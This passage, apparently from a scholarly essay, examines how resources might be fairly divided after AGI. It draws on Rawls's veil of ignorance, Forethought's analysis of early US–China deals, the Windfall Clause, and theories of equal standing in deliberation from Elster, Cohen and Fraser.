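Rawls replies that he uses the imagined agreement to work out what follows from conditions people already accept, such as that nobody should be able to tailor principles to their own case. The agreement itself creates no new obligations. People who accept the conditions, and agree that certain principles follow from them, already have a reason to accept the principles, and it would be inconsistent of them to refuse because they never actually made the agreement.

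This answers Dworkin, but it limits what the veil can do at a founding. The veil gives people a way to criticise a proposed division, and perhaps to embarrass those who defend it, but it does not persuade a party that rejects its conditions. Rawls hopes that philosophical reflection might persuade such a party, but A can keep its 15 units while it reflects. The parties still have to reach an actual agreement, and A will know what it owns when it decides whether to sign.

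### Keeping to the principles afterwards

Rawls does consider what happens when people learn their positions. The parties must choose in good faith, so they may only choose principles they expect to be able to follow willingly, however things turn out. He calls the difficulty of following them willingly the *strains of commitment*. Under the last system in the table, the worse-off half would have to accept 4 units so that the others could have 20. Rawls thinks few people could do this without resentment, and that the parties should therefore reject it.

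The strain also falls on the winners. Suppose the parties agree on 11 units each, and A then discovers that it could have had 15. Rawls argues that nobody can live well without a scheme of cooperation, so the better-off should offer terms that others will willingly accept. This gives A a practical reason to keep its word, but the reason disappears, like the masters' in Gauthier's parable, if A owns enough robots to do without the others' cooperation. Only A's sense of justice and whatever enforcement the others had arranged in time could then hold it to the agreement. Rawls can assume that everyone will comply with the principles because he is describing an ideal society, but nobody at a real founding could assume that.

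Frohlich and Oppenheimer describe how people who thought a rule was fair before they knew their incomes might support it less once they see their tax bills and start to feel entitled to what they have earned. To test this, they had subjects do several rounds of paid work under a redistributive rule, and support for the rule held up.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, suggested asking what principles people would choose for AI from behind the veil, and thought they might want it to benefit the worst-off most. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried this with 2,508 people in five online studies. Each participant harvested trees for a small bonus in one of four fields, some with far more trees than others. An AI assistant could help either the players in the poorest fields or those in the richest, where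 it would collect more trees overall. Some participants chose the assistant's rule before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

In the second study, with 890 people, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. The researchers found an effect in the same direction in four of the five studies, but no clear effect in the fifth, where they had replaced the descriptions of the rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". Participants could not choose a guaranteed minimum combined with a high average, so the results do not conflict with what the students chose in 1987.

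The researchers then assigned participants to new fields and asked them to choose again, knowing their position. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off would now earn more by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their rule, compared with 30% of those who had known their field from the start. Among participants who had chosen the largest total harvest and would now lose by it, only 29% of those who had first chosen behind the veil and 33% of the others kept their rule.

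Part of the gap between 66% and 30% is unsurprising, because participants who knew they had a poor field could choose a rule that helped the worst-off out of self-interest, and would drop it when they moved to a rich one. The second choice was also hypothetical, and the total harvesting bonus was only £1.50. When participants knew that the other players were computer programs, the veil no longer made a detectable difference to whether they kept their rule.

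The participants' reasons are more relevant to the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi, who both describe the choice as a self-interested decision under uncertainty. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness explained about 51% of the variation in their choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk explained about 6.5%. They gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choices. Still, many seem to have treated the veil as a reminder to be fair, and it might have the same effect on negotiators. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing whether people choose differently when one of the players already owns the AI system, as somebody would at a founding.

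Critics also doubt that people can set aside who they are, even when they try. A wealthy man who imagines not knowing his income still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) takes up this criticism and asks whether large language models could help people reason about fairness without making the decision for them. A model might well detect when a delegate's argument depended on the delegate's own wealth. But the best models belong to companies that would have an interest in the result, and a small country would need some way to check the advice.

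### Where the equality comes from

Everyone in the original position has the same right to make proposals and give reasons, and nobody can profit from being rich or clever. Buchanan would ask why people should start there, when they are not equal in fact. Rawls openly says that he designed the situation with its results in mind: "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." If he needs a view about fair results to design a fair procedure, his justification still seems circular, but at an earlier step.

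Rawls's answer is a method he calls *reflective equilibrium*. People start with a description of the original position that seems reasonable and work out which principles the parties would choose. They then compare these principles with judgements they are confident about, for example that racial discrimination is unjust. If the two conflict, they change either the description or the judgement, and continue until the two agree.

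Scanlon (1973), in *Rawls' Theory of Justice*, denies that this is viciously circular. He compares Rawls to an arbitrator who sets up an argument between two parties so that they will agree on sensible principles. The arbitrator already has views about good and bad outcomes, but it is not obvious in advance that people's judgements about particular cases will fit their general ideas about cooperation. When they fit, each supports the other. If an apparently fair set-up led the parties to permit slavery, that would be a good reason to reject the set-up.

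Slavery is an easy case because almost everyone now agrees about it. Rawls says that people have much less assurance about the correct distribution of wealth and authority, which is what a founding would have to decide. People have even fewer settled convictions about who should own an asteroid or the income of a million AI workers. Their convictions may also depend on what they own. Rawls hides such convictions from the parties in the original position, but the people who adjust the description of that position are not behind a veil. A data-centre owner and a farmer in Malawi could each reach a reflective equilibrium, honestly and carefully, and still disagree about how much inequality is fair.

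They would also have to decide whom to imagine behind the veil. Rawls allowed in 1958 that "persons" could mean nations, business firms or churches as well as human beings, though he gave human beings a certain priority. Suppose two countries have 10 million and 100 million people, and there are 110 units to divide. If the parties are countries that do not know which one they are, maximin gives each country 55. If the parties are individual people, maximin gives each person an equal share, so the smaller country gets 10 and the larger gets 100. The parties are equally ignorant and have no bargaining power in either case, but the smaller country gets more than five times as much when the parties are countries.

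Digital minds would make this harder still. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls bases equality on the capacities for a conception of one's own good and for a sense of justice. People might never agree whether an AI system has either. If every running copy counted as a person, and copies outnumbered humans by a thousand to one, someone behind Harsanyi's veil would expect to be a copy and choose a division that suited copies. A company with enough chips could then change the division chosen by running more copies.

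## Agreeing before anyone knows who will be ahead

Rawls asks people to imagine that they don't know what they own. Sometimes people really don't know what they will end up with. In January, when a storm might still sink Marta's boat or an injury might keep Jonas ashore, the two might readily agree to share the year's earnings equally. Several writers propose settling part of the post-AGI division the same way, while the leading countries and companies still don't know which of them will win.

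### Rules that outlast anyone's forecast

The idea goes back to Buchanan and Tullock. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, they ask which voting rule a self-interested person would choose for her town. If a few residents can order road repairs at public expense, she will often pay for repairs that only help other people. If every resident must agree, anyone can hold out for better terms and the roads may stay broken. She wants the rule that minimizes the sum of these two costs. Since she cannot tell which roads will need work in twenty years, or whether she will be on the winning side of a vote, the best rule for her is also a good one for her neighbours.

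Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *The Reason of Rules*, call this the *veil of uncertainty*. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in the support price of milk because he knows what it would cost him. He might still back a rule against political interference in any price, since he cannot easily work out whether he would gain or lose overall. They argue that the more cases a rule covers and the longer it lasts, the harder it is to predict its effect on any one person.

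People behind this veil can use everything they know, and they have reason to be cautious. Brennan and Buchanan imagine a rule that picks one citizen at random to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Everyone has the same chance of being picked, but almost everyone would reject the rule because the possible losses far outweigh the possible gains.

### When a permanent rule hides nothing

Buchanan and Tullock also work out when someone would support a biased rule instead. She must foresee which issues will come up and how each rule would settle them, and she must gain more from the biased rule than she loses by it on other issues. A rocket company could easily meet these conditions. "First to land keeps the asteroid" is a general rule and could last forever, but the company knows whom the rule would favour.

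Their remaining condition is that everyone else must accept the biased rule too, so the other parties could veto the company's proposal. But the company could also veto their proposals, and the interim distribution would continue while they disagreed. Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choose a constitution unanimously. They admit that asking who chose the rule for choosing rules leads to an infinite regress, and put the question aside.

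They also write that their analysis has "little relevance" for a society split into groups so distinct that people can predict lasting coalitions, one of which starts with a clear advantage. That coalition would never have an economic reason to give the others an equal part in government. They add that this limit should not worry readers too much, because coalitions tend not to last where people can move between groups.

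A simple calculation shows how much depends on that mobility. Suppose one family is richer than another, and s is the chance that they swap places in any generation. Then:

chance of being ahead after n generations = 1/2 + (1 − 2s)^n / 2

If s is 30%, the richer family has only a 53% chance of being ahead after three generations, and both families might well agree on a rule that starts then. If s is 1%, the richer family still has a 91% chance after ten generations. Making a rule permanent does little to hide whom it will favour when positions are that stable, as they might be after AGI.

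### A gamble worth 100 units

Uncertainty may be greater before AGI than after it. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, which Forethought published in March 2026, considers a deal between the United States and China. Each starts with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. At first, each has an even chance of winning.

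The paper assumes that both governments care about the order of magnitude of what they control:

utility = log₁₀(resources)

Every tenfold increase then adds the same amount of utility. One unit is worth 0, 10 units are worth 1, and 10,000 are worth 4. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, which is also the utility of 100 units. Each government should therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble, and an even split would give it 5,000.

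If the United States instead has a chance p of winning, its gamble has a utility of 4p. An even split has a utility of log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7. The United States prefers the split as long as 4p is below 3.7, so p must be below about 92%. China's chance is 1 − p, so by the same reasoning it prefers the split as long as p is above about 8%. Outside that range, the favourite would want more than half.

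This calculation does not use the 10 units that each side holds today. An early deal therefore seems to avoid the circularity, since each side's bargaining power depends on its chances of being ahead later rather than on what it holds now.

The result depends heavily on the logarithm. A government that valued every unit equally, perhaps because it wanted to spread its ideology to as many stars as possible, would value the gamble at (10,000 + 1) / 2 = 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the even split. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of part of philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the value of extra resources may also diminish more slowly in future, for example if people can use them to buy more time.

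The deal is less sensitive to overconfidence. The paper assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each side instead thought it had an 80% chance of winning, each would want at least 1,585 units, and there are enough units to give both that many. Some division would satisfy both sides unless each put its own chance above about 92%.

### As one side pulls ahead

The surplus from a deal is what remains after each side gets as much as its gamble is worth:

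surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Leader's chance | Leader's gamble is worth | Other side's gamble is worth | Surplus | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 and 5,000 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 | 7,850 and 2,150 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 | 8,850 and 1,150 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 | 9,850 and 150 |

The surplus shrinks because raising the leader's chance from 50% to 90% increases the value of its gamble by 3,881 units and reduces the value of the other side's by only 97.

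*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* proves that delay reduces the expected surplus whatever the current odds, although a trailing side might hope its odds will improve. Suppose the leader's chance is 80%, and next year's news is equally likely to move it to 99% or 61%. Waiting for the news would leave a surplus of either 879 or 9,688, an average of about 5,280, compared with 8,409 from agreeing today.

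The leader may still prefer to wait. If the two sides always split the surplus equally, the leader would get about 5,790 units today, but waiting for the news is worth about 7,000 to it. The trailing side can solve this by offering the leader 7,100 now and keeping 2,900, about twice what waiting is worth to the trailing side.

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of the paper, concludes that deals made in ignorance tend to "reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power". That is too optimistic, because the paper leaves the division of the surplus to negotiation. The last column of the table applies Nash's solution to the paper's figures. A side with an 80% chance of taking everything gets about 78% of the resources, and a side with a 90% chance gets about 88%, so the deal gives each side a share roughly proportional to its chance of winning.

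That is still a great improvement for the weaker side, which gets 2,150 units for certain instead of a four-in-five chance of ending up with 1. But the odds depend largely on who has more chips, energy and skilled researchers when the two sides sign, so present holdings still affect the final division.

### Keeping the deal

A reader of Forethought's short version objected that powerful parties have often broken deals they made when they were weaker. The same arithmetic shows when breaking a deal would be worthwhile. Suppose a side holding 5,000 units would get 10,000 if it broke the deal successfully and 1 if it failed. This is the same gamble it gave up by signing, so it should break the deal only if its chance of success is above about 92%. To deter cheating, enforcement only has to keep both sides less confident of success than that.

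*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that two powers could uphold an agreement by growing in step, watching each other closely and retaliating against small violations before either could win outright. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored limits on nuclear weapons with satellites and inspections. They also restricted missile defences, so that each remained vulnerable to the other. This approach would work less well after AGI if one side could build a decisive technology in secret.

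Each power could also put AI systems in charge of retaliation and design them to retaliate even when doing so no longer served any purpose. It could install other systems that would damage its own side if it broke the terms. The other side would then need a way to verify what these systems would do.

More ambitiously, the two powers could create a joint military force to enforce the deal, controlled by AI systems that both had designed. Whoever captured a human force of this kind would rule the world, but an AI force might be much harder to corrupt. The powers could also merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency.

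A short-term agreement would be easier to enforce, but the powers would have to renegotiate when it expired. The new terms would reflect their strength then, so each would have reason to race for a better position beforehand. Much of the benefit of agreeing early would disappear.

The paper leaves open whether any of this would work, though its outlook is more hopeful than not. It notes that a deal can be worth signing even if it might fail. At even odds, a government that expected to end up with 1 unit whenever the deal failed should still sign if the deal had at least a 54% chance of holding, because 0.54 × 3.7 is about 2.

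### Deals people might regret

Private individuals could make early deals too. In one of the paper's examples, Annie and Bob will each have either 100 units or 10, with equal probability, depending on how rich the world becomes. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the world becomes rich, and she agrees to pay him 8 if it doesn't. The deal raises her expected holdings from 55 units to 66. Bob's uncertain holdings become worth as much to him as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6.

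Courts might not enforce such a deal. In most common-law countries, people generally cannot sign away income from a contract that does not exist yet. If the American government later gave every citizen a tradeable share in some stars, Annie could not rely on Bob's earlier promise to give her his share.

This restriction may protect people. In the 1990s the Russian government gave all citizens vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Someone who sold a claim to a star for a month's rent might regret it even more, because after AGI they might have no way to earn the money back.

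The paper therefore proposes requiring people to show that they understand a deal, limiting how much they may stake, and letting a court or a later AI model cancel deals that were foolish from the start. The court or model would have to distinguish foolish deals from unlucky ones. If Bob pays Annie 30 units because the world became rich, he has lost the bet, but the bet may still have been sensible. Governments could also make foolish deals on behalf of whole populations, especially if officials relied on AI advice that they didn't understand.

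### Parties with nothing to stake

Suppose Malawi has no chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Under the formula, its gamble is worth 10^0 = 1 unit, so it would accept any offer above that. But the two powers have no selfish reason to make it an offer, because Malawi's signature would not improve their prospects. Even a country with one chance in a thousand against a single rival could create a surplus of only about 91 units out of 10,000 by reaching an agreement.

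The two powers may be unsure which of them will win, but both know that Malawi won't. Uncertainty therefore puts only the contenders on a similar footing, and a country needs chips, energy and AI systems to be a contender. The circularity remains, because a party's holdings determine whether it has anything to trade.

Brennan and Buchanan would not accept a deal between the United States and China as a founding contract. They hold that an agreement among some of the people, with terms imposed on the rest, would have no legitimacy. This deal would impose terms on the rest of the world, because the 10,000 units are all of the world's future resources.

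Some outsiders have bargaining power for now, such as the countries that supply chips and the two powers' own workers, but Malawi and most other countries have nothing similar to withhold. Their moral case may be stronger than their bargaining position. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, she will share the risk that it destroys humanity, so they argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefit if all goes well. Her claim does not depend on anything she could offer or threaten, but it will persuade only people who care about fairness.

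The leading powers would not have to care very much about outsiders to share with them. A power with 5,000 units of resources that gave away 50 would lose about 0.004 of utility, while a country that went from 1 unit to 51 would gain 1.7. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its current size. But the outsiders would still be relying on generosity, and would have no bargaining power if that generosity ran out.

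### Promises before the windfall

In 2014, Bostrom proposed that AI developers begin to collaborate before they knew who would benefit most. *Superintelligence 28* also reports his worry that few people would see why collaboration mattered at that stage. He suggested starting with a norm, the *common good principle*, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A member of the reading group replied that everyone would favour this until someone gained an advantage.

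Bostrom and colleagues later recommended an insurance-like scheme to redistribute part of the gains from superintelligence. They thought people would want to share power as well as wealth, since most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the most detailed proposal, called for AI firms to sign a binding promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. In its illustration, a firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything beyond that. If world output were $268 trillion in 2060, as the paper projects, a firm that made $5 trillion in profit that year would owe about $488 billion.

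The promise would be cheap to make early. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that it would cost a firm with a 1% chance of earning such profits from 2060 onwards about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In return, the firm might find it easier to recruit researchers and avoid hostile regulation. Malawi could benefit without having anything to trade, though the firms would still decide whether to sign.

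Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, wrote that a key difficulty is giving firms a reason to join and confidence that the others will keep their word. O'Keefe and colleagues considered how a firm might try to escape the clause, for example by moving its profits to a subsidiary, and suggested contract terms to prevent this. They were not very confident that firms should adopt the clause.

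No major AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest precedent, which O'Keefe and colleagues cited, was OpenAI's decision to cap its investors' returns and leave anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI has since given up that arrangement and restructured as "a more conventional for-profit business" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026*, 2026). Nolan (2025) reports that regulators approved the change and that OpenAI's foundation committed $25 billion to improving health and helping society cope with AI. That sum is fixed, whereas payments under a Windfall Clause would rise with profits. This is only one case, but it suggests that a promise about distant profits may not survive once investors start to take those profits seriously.

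The Windfall Trust, which still uses the name, publishes a newsletter on the economics of AI. Its *Brief #14* describes an Anthropic plan for the government to respond in stages as AI displaces workers, beginning with wage insurance and individual capital accounts. More permanent measures, such as a basic income or a sovereign wealth fund, would come only if unemployment reached an "unprecedented" level, which the company did not specify, according to Fortune (2026). Like the Windfall Clause, the plan would have people agree now on what to do if AI makes a few of them very rich. But Anthropic is recommending a policy without binding itself to pay, and by the time unemployment reached that level, workers would have lost most of their power to insist on the plan.

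## Equal standing in deliberation, and how much distribution it already requires

People with nothing to trade may still have good reasons for what they ask for. If the parties to a founding deliberation argued instead of bargaining, they could divide resources according to those reasons, and it would matter much less that Malawi has no chips. Defenders of this idea accept that holdings give people bargaining power, but they want talks in which that power is useless because everyone has equal standing and can succeed only by persuading the others.

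### Arguing and bargaining

The political theorist Jon Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, distinguishes arguing from bargaining as ways of reaching agreement. People who argue claim that what they say is valid, while people who bargain make threats and promises, which only have to be credible. Elster takes the idea of validity from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In Habermas's account, someone who makes a serious assertion claims that she means it, and that it is true or that what it asks for is right. Anyone may challenge her to give reasons, and in an ideal discussion only the better argument changes people's minds.

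Suppose Jonas asks Marta for half the takings because he finds the fish. She can answer that the boat costs a lot to maintain, and they can discuss which contribution deserves more. If he says he will crew for another skipper, she no longer has to think about what he deserves, only about whether he would really go.

Most negotiations involve both arguing and bargaining. Elster points out that workers who can't legally strike still take part in wage talks. Even where strikes are legal, the two sides spend much of their time discussing the company's finances or next year's inflation, and nobody can bargain over a forecast.

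Argument can affect the outcome a good deal even when the parties are free to leave. Suppose A and B sincerely discuss how to divide their 22 units, but each will walk out if the result is worse than its fallback. With fallbacks of 10 and 2, A could end up with anything from 10 to 20 units depending on the arguments, so an equal split is possible. If A's fallback rises to 15 while they talk, B cannot get more than 7, however good its case is.

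### Delaware looks for an ally

*Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster, 1995) describes how the Federal Convention in Philadelphia (1787) and the Constituent Assembly in France (1789–1791) both used threats based on resources from outside the political system. People expect impartial arguments from anyone who writes rules for future generations, but constitution writers usually work in a crisis, when some of them are backed by armies or crowds.

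In Philadelphia, the large states wanted seats in the Senate to depend on population, and the small states wanted equal representation. On 30 June, Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally to "take them by the hand and do them justice". Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania answered on 5 July that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would, and that the stronger side would hang the weaker as traitors. Both sides later rephrased their threats as warnings about what would happen regardless of their wishes.

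The small states got equal seats, though Elster judges that the threat to leave the Union over proportional representation in the Senate failed. He judges that the threat to leave over slavery succeeded, at a convention where no enslaved person had a seat.

The voting rule may have mattered as much as the threats. Each state had one vote at the convention, though Virginia had more than ten times as many people as Delaware. When the delegates set up a committee to find a compromise on the Senate, James Wilson of Pennsylvania objected that it would decide by the rule that one side disputed. Elster records that his objection failed. This is the justificatory circle in a real founding, since the delegates were debating whether states should count equally under a procedure that already counted them equally.

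### Troops at Versailles, crowds in Paris

In early July 1789, Louis XVI brought more troops to the area around Versailles, where the French assembly was meeting, and everyone understood the threat. The Comte de Mirabeau, one of the assembly's leading speakers, responded with a public warning that the soldiers might forget their contract and remember that they were men, and the warning itself could help make this happen.

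The King claimed that the troops were there to control Paris. He said he would gladly move the assembly to Noyon or Soissons if the troops bothered it. The delegates could not accept, because they relied on the Paris crowds for pressure and both towns were too far away. They asked him to withdraw the troops and promised to send a delegation to Paris to help restore order if he did. The next day the Bastille fell, and he sent the troops away.

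The crowds soon put pressure on the delegates too. Radicals insisted on roll-call votes so that spectators could see who opposed them and circulate the names in Paris. Elster thinks the delegates' fear did much to defeat proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto. Yet the speakers framed every argument in terms of the public interest, so someone who read only the debates would see almost no bargaining.

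The episode complicates the case for banning threats from founding talks. If nobody had been able to threaten anyone that July, the King would have stayed in power and the commoners would have had only their arguments. A ban helps the weak less when the status quo, which continues if there is no agreement, already favors the strong.

### Reasons as a disguise

A selfish party may still find it useful to argue. Elster describes how negotiators replace a threat with a warning, or an interest with a principle that serves it. Doing so can limit what they demand later. A rocket company that defends "first to land keeps the asteroid" as a reward for investment will find it awkward to oppose the same reward for a rival that lands first somewhere else. But a company with good lawyers can usually find a principle that barely limits it.

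The disguise limits people more when the public is listening. The Philadelphia delegates met in secret so that pride would not stop them from changing their minds. Elster argues that secrecy improves discussion in this way but also makes hard bargaining easier, because people have less need to pretend that they are serving the public. He recommends combining private committees with public sessions of the full assembly. He would also keep the assembly away from large cities and soldiers, and set a deadline so that no group can win by stalling.

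Distance from soldiers and crowds would have helped in 1789, but a company could cut off a country's AI systems from anywhere in the world. The deadline would be more useful after AGI, since the party that collects the AI revenue in the meantime could otherwise go on arguing indefinitely. Elster also warns that people who have all the time they need may never agree, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to spend centuries on a long reflection. But a deadline helps the weaker side only if they would be better off after it passes than under the interim division.

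### What people need in order to take part as equals

The philosopher Joshua Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) gives the classic account of equality in deliberation. The parties must be formally equal, so that the same rules apply to everyone and each has an equal voice in the decision (quoted in Méndez, *Equal Opportunity and Good Democratic Outcomes*). They must also be substantively equal, so that the existing distribution of power and resources does not affect anyone's chance to contribute and has no authority in the discussion. An owner could therefore argue that keeping its data centres would benefit everybody, but could not treat its current ownership as settling the matter. Buchanan's rule that rights change only with the holders' consent would fail this test.

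Jack Knight and James Johnson argued in 1997 that equal standing in deliberation requires an equal opportunity for political influence. They did not ask for equal influence, because a better argument should have more effect than a worse one. *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation* describes the same ideal among deliberative democrats generally, that a speaker's influence should match the strength of her reasons. Equal opportunity takes more than permission to speak, because people also have to be able to work out what they want and put it in terms that others will take seriously. Someone who left school at twelve may need more help than a lawyer to have the same opportunity, so giving both the same resources would not make them equal.

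Rawls reached a similar condition from his principle of equal liberty. He held that the political liberties must have *fair value*, so that similarly able and motivated people have about the same chance of holding office and influencing policy, whatever their economic class. He suggested public funding for political parties and widespread ownership of property. In *Two Pictures of Justice*, Forst quotes Rawls's complaint that welfare-state capitalism lets "a small part of society" control the economy and, indirectly, political life. By that standard, a company could pay everyone a generous income and still deny them the fair value of their political liberties if it kept all the data centres.

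Equal standing thus requires both a minimum of resources for everyone and some limit on what the rich can do with their wealth. The minimum includes things like food, education, advice and time off work, since a person who needs tomorrow's wages cannot spend two years in talks. The limit could be quite modest if wealth gave people influence only inside the meeting. Equal speaking time and a ban on gifts to delegates would then remove much of that influence without taking anyone's wealth.

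But those rules don't affect a party's ability to leave. Suppose A's fallback is 15 and B's is 2, and a charity raises B's to 6. A would still leave rather than accept an equal split of the 22 units, which would give it only 11. If A has to provide the 4 units instead, its fallback drops to 11 and an equal split becomes just acceptable. Giving weaker parties enough to live on helps them take part, but sometimes only reducing what stronger parties hold can widen the range of results they could all reach through argument.

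Cohen seems to accept this. In a later essay, which Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) discusses, he argues that deliberation should build on a transformation of power relations rather than substitute for one. That view is sensible, but it means the parties must still make a decision about distribution before they can deliberate as equals.

### How much wealth buys in American politics

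How much distribution equal standing requires depends on how easily people can turn wealth into influence. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared American policy with the positions of interest groups and with survey estimates of what people at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution wanted. The data covered 1,779 national policy questions from 1981 to 2002 (USC Bedrosian Center, *Effect of Average American on U.S. Government’s Policies*). Economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence, and average citizens had little or none. When four in five affluent people favoured a change, the government adopted it about 45% of the time, compared with 18% when only one in five did.

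Gilens and Page's result depends on separating the effects of groups that mostly agree. Bashir's (2015) critique notes that average citizens' preferences appear to have a significant effect when tested alone. The effect falls almost to zero only when all three groups are in the same model. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the remaining 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

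Anticipating an objection, Gilens and Page explained that they had measured ordinary citizens' preferences more directly than the other groups' positions, so errors in the data should have made citizens look more influential than they were (quoted in Econlib 2014). In a later reply to critics, excerpted on Election Law Blog, they repeated that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence".

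That is too strong given the 53% and 47%, though counting wins ignores how much each side cared and how large the stakes were. Middle-income Americans often get what they want, but perhaps partly because richer people want it too. They could rely on such agreement much less at a founding, because the parties would be dividing resources among themselves and their interests would conflict directly. The affluent people in the study were also mostly well-paid professionals, so the study provides little evidence about how much influence the owner of a leading AI company would have.

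Even popular changes often fail, as the 45% figure shows. People who benefit from the existing arrangement have an advantage over those who want to replace it, which is worrying if that arrangement is an interim division that nobody chose.

### Who sways a small group

The evidence from organised deliberation is more encouraging. In a deliberative poll, researchers invite a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, and have them discuss an issue in small moderated groups and then question experts. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined 2,601 group-issue combinations from 21 such polls to see whether groups moved towards the views their more advantaged members held at the start. They found no strong or regular movement of that kind, and a faint tendency in the opposite direction.

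Speaking time can be less equal than changes of opinion. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) asked 94 small groups to choose a principle for distributing income, much as Frohlich and Oppenheimer had done. Women spoke far less than their share when they were in the minority and the group decided by majority rule. The gap disappeared when the decision had to be unanimous. The study concerns gender, but poorer delegates might also speak up more, and get more attention, if the others needed their votes.

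How participants are selected also matters, because open meetings tend to attract people with time and confidence. *Which conception of political equality do deliberative mini-publics promote?* distinguishes an equal opportunity to take part from an equal probability of being present, which a lottery provides. A founding assembly chosen by lot from the world's population would include many farmers and very few owners of data centres.

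Software may help equalise influence within a group. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a language model, the "Habermas Machine", to write statements that all members of a group could support. It predicted how each member would rank several drafts, combined the rankings using a voting rule, and revised the winner after members raised objections. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the revised versions gave weight to the minority's criticisms. Under such a procedure, a confident speaker gains nothing by talking over the others. But the researchers did not test what happens when some members are much richer than others.

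Together these studies suggest that organisers can give participants roughly equal standing inside a room at modest cost, by paying for travel and briefings, choosing who attends, and employing moderators. This is good evidence that rich and educated people do not automatically dominate a well-run discussion. But the participants have no armies, none of them owns what they are discussing, and the result usually binds nobody, so the studies are not evidence that such people would let a group decide what they own.

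### Fraser's circle

The philosopher Nancy Fraser addresses the justificatory circle more openly than most. She thinks justice requires *parity of participation*, meaning social arrangements that let all adults deal with one another as peers. Everyone must have enough resources to be independent and have a voice. They also need equal respect, which money does not guarantee. Fraser gives the example of a Black Wall Street banker who cannot get a taxi. She later added fair political representation as a third requirement.

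Fraser leaves it to public debate to decide what parity requires in each case. But *On the Circularity of Democratic Justice* quotes her as saying that "fair democratic deliberation presupposes that participatory parity already exists". She grants that the account is circular but denies that the circle is vicious, because people take part in social life on two levels, both in practices such as elections and in criticism of those practices. Women who could not vote, for instance, could still argue in public that they should be able to.

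This removes the logical paradox, since no one has to use a debate to prove that the same debate is fair, but it doesn't ensure that the criticism has any effect. Critics also need time, education and an audience, and people can lack these for the same reasons they lack the vote.

Fraser also answers that deliberation only has to be "good enough". A round of debate is good enough if it reduces disparities, so that the next round is fairer and can reduce them further. In the example, A and B might move from 15 and 7 to 14 and 8, and B might use its extra unit to argue for 13 and 9. The process could approach fairness without either round being fully fair.

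*On the Circularity of Democratic Justice* objects that the process can just as easily run the other way, with unfair debates producing unjust results that make later debates less fair. To reverse this decline, those in power would need a motive to share it, correct information about whom they were excluding, and the means to include them. A party that benefits from the voting system has little reason to change it, and through most of the nineteenth century most male citizens saw no good reason to let women vote.

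Powerful groups do sometimes share their power with those they have excluded. All-male parliaments eventually gave women the vote, starting with New Zealand's in 1893, but this took decades of campaigning and many elections. Fraser's answer relies on later rounds of deliberation to correct earlier ones. After AGI, the first round could be the only one if the parties lock in its result.

### Forst's minimum

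Rainer Forst tries to avoid the circle by separating two tasks. The first, *fundamental justice*, gives everyone the standing to demand reasons for the rules they live under and to reject bad reasons. People with that standing can then take up the second, *full justice*, which includes working out who should get which goods.

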